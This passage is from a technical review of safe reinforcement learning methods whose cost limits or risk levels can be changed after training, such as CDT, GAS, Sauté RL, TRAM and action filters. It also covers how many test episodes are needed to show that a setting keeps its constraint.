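The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), introduced in 2023, learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. It uses the type of network behind language models to predict each recorded action from the state and the reward and cost still to come. At deployment, the operator replaces those last two inputs with a desired total reward and a cost limit, and a program subtracts the actual reward and cost from them after every step.

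CDT treats the limit as a value to match, not as a maximum. According to Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the ideal network with unlimited data would choose actions with probability

$$\pi(a|s) = \pi_\beta(a|s)\,\frac{P(F\,|\,s,a)}{P(F\,|\,s)},$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that produced the recordings and $F$ is the requested pair of return and cost. The network thus prefers actions that often preceded this exact result.

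That can go wrong even with the delivery robot's two routes. If the operator asks for a return of 10 and no collisions, the robot takes route A, because every recorded trip with that result did. It then collides on 10 percent of its trips. If the operator asks for a return of 5 and no collisions, it takes route B. Both requests set the same collision limit, but whether the robot stays within it depends on the requested return.

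The guarantee is also weaker for rare requests. Bai and colleagues bound the gap between the requested and the average actual values by a quantity proportional to $1/p_F + 2$, where $p_F$ is the probability of the requested pair of limit and return in the recordings. If that probability falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, the bound becomes 8.5 times as large. Pairs that combine a strict limit with a high return are often rare in the recordings.

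*GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the training so that the limit works as a maximum. It pairs each recording with random limits at or above the recording's actual cost, so a recording with a cost of 10 can serve as an example for a limit of 10 or 50. The algorithm then estimates the best return that the recordings support within the limit, and aims for that return instead of the operator's figure.

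One experiment compared GAS with CDT and two other methods that accept new limits, CAPS and CCAC. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CAPS as switching between trained policies with different trade-offs. CCAC uses reinforcement learning with a single policy. Strict limits were 10, 20 and 30 percent of each task's maximum cost, and loose ones were 70, 80 and 90 percent. A ratio above 1 means the average cost exceeded the limit.

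| Method | Cost ÷ limit, strict | Tasks over the limit, strict | Cost ÷ limit, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1.12 | 5 of 8 | 0.76 |
| CAPS | 0.69 | 2 of 8 | 0.75 |
| CCAC | 1.31 | 3 of 8 | 0.65 |
| GAS | 0.67 | 0 of 8 | 0.87 |

In four further tasks with strict limits, GAS again stayed below the limit on average, while CDT's cost was more than twice the limit in two of them. But each task's result is an average over three limits and five training runs, which can hide violations. For the drone on the circle, GAS's ratio of cost to limit averaged 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so GAS probably exceeded the limit in some runs.

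Other successors make similar corrections. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps only recordings within the limit and adds the unused part of the limit to each one's remaining cost. With a limit of 25, a recording with a cost of 10 has 15 added, so it starts from 25 like all the others. This makes better use of the data, but it trains the policy for one fixed limit. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the limit adjustable and adds a critic's estimates to the training. It reports more reliable cost control than CDT across limits, and attributes CDT's weaker results to noisy estimates of the remaining cost.

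### Keeping the remaining budget in the state

A policy that only knows its original limit cannot tell how much of it an unlucky start has already used. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, therefore add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state. It starts at the limit $d$ and changes by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - \ell_t}{\gamma},$$

where $\ell_t$ is the cost of step $t$. This is the same update as for the remaining threshold in static CVaR, with cost in place of reward. In their experiments they did not discount costs, so $z_t$ was simply the limit minus the cost so far.

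Once the budget is negative, every step brings a large penalty $n$ instead of the usual reward. With this penalty, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve the problem without a Lagrange multiplier. In the earlier example, the robot chooses three times between a corridor with a cost of 2 and a yard with a cost of 1, with a total limit of 4. After one corridor it has 2 left, which is just enough for two yards. A policy that accounts for this can avoid the second corridor, which the simple filter allowed.

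Sootla and colleagues call the resulting policies safe "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. They prove that if $n$ is infinite, any optimal policy with a finite expected penalty never exceeds the limit. A trained network with a finite $n$ has no such guarantee. On a double pendulum, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of test episodes with unusually high costs, but raising $n$ to 10,000 or more brought some back, probably because of numerical problems. A few episodes also exceeded the limit in a more complex navigation task.

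The operator changes the limit by starting the episode with a different budget. Double pendulum policies trained at a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, but some episodes exceeded the limit. Policies trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the limits better. This evidence is more direct than any available for changing the risk level, because the experiment changed the setting of a trained policy and then measured whether it kept to the limit.

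The published code divides the remaining budget by $d$, so under the printed formula every episode starts at 1, whatever the limit. A policy given only this number gets the same starting input for a budget of 40 as for one of 80. A reimplementation can avoid this by dividing by a fixed number, such as the largest budget in training.

Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, track the cost so far and show which penalties enforce which kinds of limit. In their basic version, an episode whose total cost $C$ exceeds $d$ loses $\lambda C$ from its return. Let $V_{\text{free}}$ be the best average return without any limit, and $V_{\text{safe}}$ the best average return of a policy that never exceeds it. The best policy under the penalty must do at least as well as the safe one, so its average penalty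 is at most $V_{\text{free}} - V_{\text{safe}}$. Every penalized episode costs more than $d$, and therefore

$$P(C > d) \le \frac{V_{\text{free}} - V_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda d}.$$

If the two returns are 100 and 80, the limit is 25 and $\lambda = 16$, at most 5 percent of episodes exceed the limit. If the operator lowers the limit to 10 and the best safe return falls from 80 to 70, the bound rises to 19 percent with the same $\lambda$. A policy trained with one penalty for all limits therefore has its weakest guarantee at the strictest limits.

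For a tail limit, Jiang and colleagues penalize only the part of the cost above $d$. The result is an optimal policy under some limit $\beta$ on the average excess, $\mathbb{E}[(C-d)^+] \le \beta$. They call this a CVaR constraint, although it does not limit the CVaR to $d$. The CVaR formula for costs gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d + \frac{\beta}{\alpha},$$

so with $d = 25$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ the worst tenth of episodes may cost 30 on average. The penalty coefficient determines $\beta$ indirectly, so an operator cannot simply enter it.

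In a simulated merging task, this method did slightly better than Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic on both reward and cost. The main experiments never changed the limit after training, although tracking the cost accumulated so far would make that possible in principle.

### TRAM: penalizing a hazard named at deployment

All the methods above need the cost signal during training. If a building's owner closes off part of a corridor after training, a policy trained without that hazard has no cost estimate for it. *TRAM* (Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, 2024; current version November 2026) addresses this by choosing among fixed policies that were all trained without a risk penalty.

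For the new task, the program estimates the value $Q_j(s,a)$ of each action under each source policy $j$. It also estimates a risk $\rho_j$ for the whole policy, such as the probability of hitting the new barrier. At every step, the agent takes the action with the highest score

$$S_j(s,a) = Q_j(s,a) - c\,\rho_j$$

over all source policies and actions, where $c$ sets the weight of the risk. Suppose one policy has a value of 10 and hits the barrier in 40 percent of episodes, while another has a value of 8 and hits it in 5 percent. At $c = 5$ the scores are 8 and 7.75, so the agent uses the first policy. At $c = 10$ they are 6 and 7.5, and it uses the second.

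The paper argues that caution about the variance of returns can't replace such a penalty. If the environment and the policy are fully predictable, every run gives the same return, so the variance is zero even when the path crosses a danger zone. CVaR then equals that return at every $\alpha$, so lowering the risk level cannot make the agent avoid a new hazard on a predictable path. When returns vary, the path with the smaller variance may still cross the hazard.

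In an experiment with a two-jointed arm, four source policies had learned to reach different goals. The researchers then added a new goal and a barrier. With TRAM, the tip of the arm entered the barrier in 26 percent of 100 tests, down from 85 percent, but the arm ended slightly further from its goal. Over 1,000 episodes of a navigation task from Safety-Gymnasium, TRAM reduced the share with a barrier hit from 50.2 to 20.9 percent.

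A second navigation experiment, with a different goal, compared TRAM with a constrained PPO policy. That policy trained on the new task itself for about 40 minutes, with a target of hits in at most 10 percent of episodes.

| Method | Reached the goal | Hit the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained PPO | 99.7% | 24.0% |
| TRAM, c = 64,000 | 63.0% | 36.0% |
| TRAM, c = 128,000 | 36.6% | 29.0% |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 8.6% |

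Retraining did better on both measures than TRAM's two milder settings. TRAM's most cautious setting had fewer hits than retraining, but the agent rarely completed the task. The retrained PPO policy also missed its own safety target.

The weight $c$ is as hard to interpret as a penalty coefficient. It was 5 for the arm but had to be between about 10,000 and 1,000,000 for navigation, where the values were much larger. Raising $c$ does not always reduce risk. With the largest barrier, doubling $c$ from 128,000 to 256,000 raised the hit rate from 45 to 55 percent, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors. Hits also rose at three of the other four barrier sizes. Chehade and colleagues attribute this to limited test data and to switching between policies with similar risks.

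When the barrier changes, TRAM needs new risk estimates but no new training. The program has to run every source policy against the new barrier, at about 0.94 seconds per run. With 200 runs for each of the 39 policies in this experiment, that would take about two hours in sequence or about three minutes in parallel. These runs need a simulator or a safe test area that contains the new hazard.

Chehade and colleagues prove bounds on how much value the agent can lose compared with a policy that ignores risk. They state that these bounds do not guarantee that the agent meets a hard constraint or minimizes risk. One reason is that $\rho_j$ describes a source policy followed from start to finish, whereas the agent switches between policies. If one policy passes a hazard on the left and another passes it on the right, both have low risk, but an agent that switches between them could drive into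 the hazard. For some risk measures, they bound the combined policy's risk by an average of the source risks plus a term for this mismatch. Calculating that term requires knowing where the combined policy goes.

The paper also applies the scoring rule to two 7-billion-parameter language models. At each token, the rule weighs the expected score of a model's continuation against how far that model's next-token probabilities are from those of a safe reference model. GPT-4 generally rated the resulting answers above those chosen by score alone. The bounds do not cover this experiment, because its penalty applies to next-token probabilities rather than to how much time a policy spends in each state.

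### Blocking unsafe actions

An *action filter*, a check separate from the policy, can stop unsafe actions at any risk level. It either allows the agent's proposed action or substitutes a backup action, such as braking. Kamran and colleagues' driving study used such a filter, and no car collided at any risk level. Designers need to specify the forbidden states, a model of how the world may respond, and a backup action that works.

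Let $K$ be a set of permitted states from which the backup action always leads to another state in $K$. The filter allows an action only if

$$f(s,a,w) \in K \quad\text{for every disturbance } w \text{ in the model},$$

where $f$ gives the next state. If the robot starts in $K$, it stays there, because every allowed action and every backup action keeps it there. The argument does not mention the policy, so it holds at any $\alpha$, even for a badly trained critic.

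The safety filter depends on an accurate model of how the robot moves. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second, chooses an action every 0.15 seconds and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It can travel 0.3 metres before its next decision and needs another 1 metre to stop, so the filter has to start braking 1.3 metres before a wall. If a wet floor halves the braking, the robot hits the wall at 1.4 metres per second. A filter designed for the weaker braking would start 2.3 metres away and prevent the collision, but it would also slow the robot down on dry floors.

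The operator can add a forbidden area or a wider margin without retraining, as long as the robot is still in the new set $K$. If someone steps out half a metre ahead, the robot may have no backup action that prevents a collision. A filter that only limits the probability of failure gives a weaker guarantee. If it accepts a risk of 0.1 percent at every step, up to 63 percent of 1,000-step episodes can fail, assuming independent steps.

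If no model is available, a cost critic can be used instead. Jiang and colleagues allow an action only if the cost so far plus the predicted future cost is within the limit, which would block the second corridor in the three-choice example. But the critic predicts an average and may be wrong, so a single episode can still exceed the limit. When no action passes the check, one version of the method takes the action with the lowest predicted future cost, which may still be too high. Yao and colleagues point out that methods that correct unsafe behaviour with a backup policy need that policy in advance.

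The table compares these methods with changing a risk level. The guarantees are theoretical ones and depend on the assumptions described above.

| Method | What the operator can change | What designers must know beforehand | What is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-conditioned policy | Weight given to low returns | Rewards, risk measure and range of levels | Nothing about cost |
| Budgeted reinforcement learning | Limit on average cost | Cost signal and range of limits | Limit holds for the exact solution, but learning may not find it |
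| CCPO | Limit on average cost | Cost signal and a few limits across the range | Bounded excess, if the critic has the assumed form |
| Models trained on recordings | Cost limit, and for CDT the desired return | Recorded costs, with examples close to the request | For CDT, a bounded gap between request and result in an idealized case |
| Remaining budget in the state | Limit on each episode's cost | Cost signal and preferably a range of limits | No violations, for an exact solution with an infinite penalty |
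| TRAM | Goal, hazard and weight of the risk | A varied set of policies, but not the hazard | Bounded loss of value, but no hard constraint |
| Worst-case action filter | Forbidden states and margins | Possible disturbances and a working backup action | No forbidden state, if the model is right and the start is safe |

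## How much testing would show that a risk setting keeps a constraint?

If a robot completes about 300 independent trials at one risk setting without a violation, engineers can be 95 percent confident that it violates the constraint in at most 1 percent of episodes. Most of the hardware tests described in earlier sections had 20 or fewer trials per setting.

### Counting violations

If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent trials without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

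$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Trials, all without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | RC-DSAC's office runs at α = 0.25 |
| 10 | 26% | Kim and Oh's real-world episodes |
| 15 | 18% | The nano drone with an automatic level |
| 59 | 5% | |
| 300 | 1% | |

Kim and Oh's ten episodes are consistent with their target of about 5 percent violations, but also with a rate of 26 percent.

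A safe setting can fail such a test by chance. If its true violation rate is 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one violation in 300 trials is about 26 percent. Engineers who want to allow one violation need about 470 trials for the same 1 percent bound, and they have to choose that allowance before testing starts.

Testing several settings raises the chance that at least one unsafe setting passes. With five unsafe settings and a 5 percent error rate for each test, that chance can reach 23 percent. Dividing the 5 percent among the five tests keeps the overall chance at or below 5 percent, but each setting then needs about 460 clean trials, or 2,300 in total. This is necessary only if the engineers will release whichever settings pass. If they will release none unless all five pass, 300 clean trials each are enough, because any unsafe setting has at most a 5 percent chance of passing its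 own test.

Comparing two settings is even harder. On the lower step, ANYmal failed in 4 of 8 trials at the cautious setting and 3 of 8 at the bold one. Seven failures cannot split evenly, so this is the smallest difference possible. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) illustrates a Bayesian analysis that treats every failure rate as equally likely before testing. Applied to ANYmal, it gives a 32 percent probability that the cautious setting fails less often. According to *Physical AI* (2026), distinguishing success rates of 60 and 70 percent takes about 356 trials per policy, at a 5 percent significance level and with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. By the same calculation, distinguishing ANYmal's two observed failure rates would take about 250 trials per setting.

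Graded scores can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports a case in which 18 trials with a continuous score were as informative as 80 that recorded only success or failure. An episode's total cost is already a graded score, but this helps little if almost every episode has zero cost.

### Limits on the tail

A limit on the CVaR of cost needs more data than a limit on the average. Suppose an episode costs between 0 and $B$. With 95 percent confidence, the true average exceeds the measured one by at most

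$$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}},$$

and the true CVaR at cost level $\alpha_C$ exceeds the measured one by at most

$$\frac{B}{\alpha_C}\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}.$$

The square root is the most by which the test may underestimate the probability of exceeding any given cost. CVaR multiplies this error by $1/\alpha_C$ because it averages over only a fraction $\alpha_C$ of episodes. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) proved an early bound that depends on the CVaR level in the same way, apart from a logarithmic factor. If costs go up to 100 and the engineers accept a margin of 5, they need about 600 episodes for the average cost and 60,000 for the CVaR at $\alpha_C = 0.1$.

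The hundredfold difference can actually occur. Suppose a collision costs 100, happens in 1 percent of episodes, and is the only source of cost. The CVaR at 0.1 is then ten times the average, and so is its standard error for the same number of episodes. Estimating the average with a standard error of 1 takes about 100 episodes, while estimating the CVaR that precisely takes about 10,000.

In other cases the formula is too pessimistic. If 1,000 test episodes all have zero cost, it still allows a CVaR as high as 39. The bound for clean trials limits the probability of any cost to 0.3 percent, and therefore the CVaR to 3. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) gives bounds that focus their precision on the tail, and divides the error rate among the models being tested so that the bounds hold for all of them at once. According to *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026), this approach often still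 overestimates the risk.

### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests. Its examples come from image recognition and medical data, but the method makes no assumptions about the model, so engineers can apply it to a trained policy.

They first fix the settings to test, the permitted violation rate $q$ and the error rate $\delta$. For each setting they run $n$ episodes, count the violations $k$, and calculate the p-value

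$$P\big(\mathrm{Binomial}(n,q) \le k\big),$$

which is the chance of so few violations if the true rate were exactly $q$. A setting passes if its p-value is low enough. In the simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, the threshold is $\delta$ divided by the number of settings. In *fixed-sequence testing*, the engineers choose an order in advance, test each setting at the full $\delta$, and stop at the first failure.

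Suppose a robot may violate its constraint in at most 5 percent of episodes, $\delta$ is 0.05, and each of five risk levels gets 200 test episodes. The fixed sequence for testing the levels is 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 0.1.

| Risk level α | Violations | p-value | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 0.92 | fails | fails, testing stops |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.026 | fails | passes |
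| 0.5 | 2 | 0.002 | passes | passes |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.009 | passes | passes |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.70 | fails | not tested |

With probability at least 95 percent, all the settings that pass meet the limit. The engineers can then release the passing setting with the highest return, even if they measured the return in the same episodes. If no setting passes, the method gives no recommendation.

The guarantee requires independent episodes drawn from the conditions of use, but violations need not become rarer as $\alpha$ falls. The order of a fixed sequence affects only how many settings pass. In this example, testing from the most cautious level to the boldest would stop at 0.1, and no setting would pass.

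For a limit $d$ on average cost, the p-value can be $\exp(-2n(d-\bar C)^2/B^2)$ if the measured average $\bar C$ is below $d$, and 1 otherwise. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives this formula for costs between 0 and 1. With several constraints, a setting's p-value is the largest of its p-values for the individual constraints. Testing only one constraint can miss violations of another. In a wireless-network example in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026), settings chosen to limit the delay for one class of users exceeded the limit for another class in 83 percent of runs.

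Farzaneh and Simeone also describe an adaptive version that lets engineers stop as soon as they have enough evidence. Each setting starts with a score of 1. After each episode, the score is multiplied by

$$1 + \mu\,(q - L),$$

where $L$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\mu$ is at most $1/(1-q)$. If the true violation rate is $q$ or higher, the score does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. A single setting therefore passes when its score reaches 20.

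At $q = 0.01$ and the largest $\mu$, this takes 299 clean episodes, but a single violation permanently reduces the score to zero. With half that $\mu$, it takes 595 clean episodes, and each violation halves the score, which adds about 138 clean episodes to the total. One motivation Farzaneh and Simeone give is choosing among robot policies learned from recorded data, because every real trial costs money and may cause harm. But their worked example of the adaptive method is a wireless scheduler.

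### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, present a method that accepts more violations but gives a weaker guarantee. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the measured average loss at setting $\lambda$, where a higher $\lambda$ means more caution, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. The method chooses the smallest $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le q.$$

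The second term allows for the worst result in the next episode. With 200 episodes and a 5 percent limit on violations, a setting can have up to 9 violations, compared with 4 for a single setting under *Learn then Test*. But the guarantee holds only on average over possible test sets, so the setting chosen from one test set may have a violation rate above 5 percent.

The method also assumes that more caution never increases the loss in any episode. Risk levels can break this assumption. Lin and colleagues' boat, for example, left its area more often at lower $\alpha$. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the assumption fails, the average loss can be almost as high as $B$. Their simplest remedy replaces the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any more cautious one. For the boat, every level bolder than $\alpha = 0.25$ would be assigned at least that level's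 29 percent departure rate, so a 10 percent limit would rule out even the three levels that actually met it.

Two papers weaken the assumption. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) bases the guarantee on stability, meaning that removing one episode from the data has little effect on the result. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for losses that change smoothly with the setting. The delivery robot does not meet this smoothness condition because its collision rate jumps at $\alpha = 0.6$.

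Prinster and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting how far a new policy may depart from a safe one:

$$\pi_\beta(a|s) \propto \min\{\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a|s)\}.$$

The algorithm raises $\beta$ from a low value as long as the estimated risk, including an allowance for a bad next result, stays within the limit. In principle, $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ could be the policy at a risk level that has passed its tests, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the policy at an untested level. The method needs the exact probability of every action. Both policies must also be able to take the same actions, so an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action would need added randomness. The experiments covered medical question answering, choosing training data and designing sequences, so they do not show how well the method works for a robot over a long episode.

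### Estimating risk from recorded episodes

Engineers may be able to estimate a new setting's risk from episodes recorded at an old one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, first estimate the whole distribution of returns under the new policy, then calculate any risk measure from it. The same method works for total cost $C$:

$$\hat F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\mathbf 1\{C_i \le t\}, \qquad w_i = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_h|s_h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_h|s_h)}.$$

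The weight $w_i$ is large if the new policy would have been more likely to take the recorded actions than the policy that recorded them. If the estimated distribution is off by at most $\epsilon$ at every cost, the CVaR is off by at most $B\epsilon/\alpha_C$. This holds for all cost levels at once, so testing several of them needs no further correction.

Long episodes make the weights unreliable. Suppose the old policy turns left or right with equal probability at each step, and the new one turns left 60 percent of the time. The average squared weight is 1.04 after one step but about 2,550 after 200 steps. As a rough guide, 10,000 recorded episodes are about as informative as four direct tests.

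Huang and colleagues reduce the error by combining the weights with a learned model of the environment. In a cliff-walking task and a diabetes simulator, both with 200 steps, the combination gave more accurate estimates than the weights alone. With very little data, the model alone was sometimes more accurate than the combination.

No estimator can make up for actions that are missing from the recordings. If the delivery robot always took route A, its recordings contain nothing about route B. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *StepCOPS*, construct two environments that produce identical recordings, although a low quantile of the new policy's return is −1 in one and +1 in the other. Their method tests a lower quantile of a score for each candidate policy, mainly for language models, with offline reinforcement learning as a secondary case. Its guarantee covers the score, and extends to real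 returns only if low scores are at least as pessimistic as low returns.

### Changing levels and changing conditions

Tests at fixed risk levels do not cover episodes in which the operator changes the level. With five levels and 100 steps there are $5^{100}$ possible schedules, and with a continuous range there are infinitely many. Even if the operator may change the level at most once, there are 1,985 schedules. Testing each one 300 times would take almost 600,000 episodes, which may be possible in simulation but not on a real robot.

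If an automatic rule changes the risk level, about 300 episodes without a violation, run with the rule active, give the same 1 percent bound as for a fixed level. If a human operator changes it, engineers could allow changes only at the start of an episode, or test with operators who behave as they would in practice. Testing with operators covers only the habits of those who take part.

Every bound in this section also assumes that the test conditions match the conditions of use. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. If 300 trials without a collision took place in only ten layouts, and the layout determines whether the robot collides, they count as only ten trials and the bound is 26 percent.

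If any outcome may be twice as likely in use as in testing, engineers need to show a violation rate of at most 0.5 percent in testing to guarantee at most 1 percent in use, which takes about 600 trials without a violation. Limits on CVaR are more sensitive to such changes than limits on average cost. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) bounds the CVaR when the samples come from a different distribution. If costs go up to 100 and the probability of exceeding any given cost rises by up to 2 percentage points, the average can rise by 2, but the CVaR at $\alpha_C = 0.1$ can rise by 20.

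### What a study should report

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends a protocol in which researchers write down the criteria for success before the first run, have someone else score the results, and mix the policies within one session so that the scorer does not know which is running. For an adjustable risk level, a sound study would also report:

- the number of episodes and violations at every level offered, for each trained network;
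- the mean and the CVaR of both cost and return at every level, with confidence bounds;
- refusals and timeouts, counted separately from violations;
- episodes in which the level changes, including rapid changes between the extremes;
- results at levels between and beyond those used in training. Schneider and colleagues state that ANYmal's policy stayed stable outside its training range and became more cautious or bolder as expected, but they give no figures.
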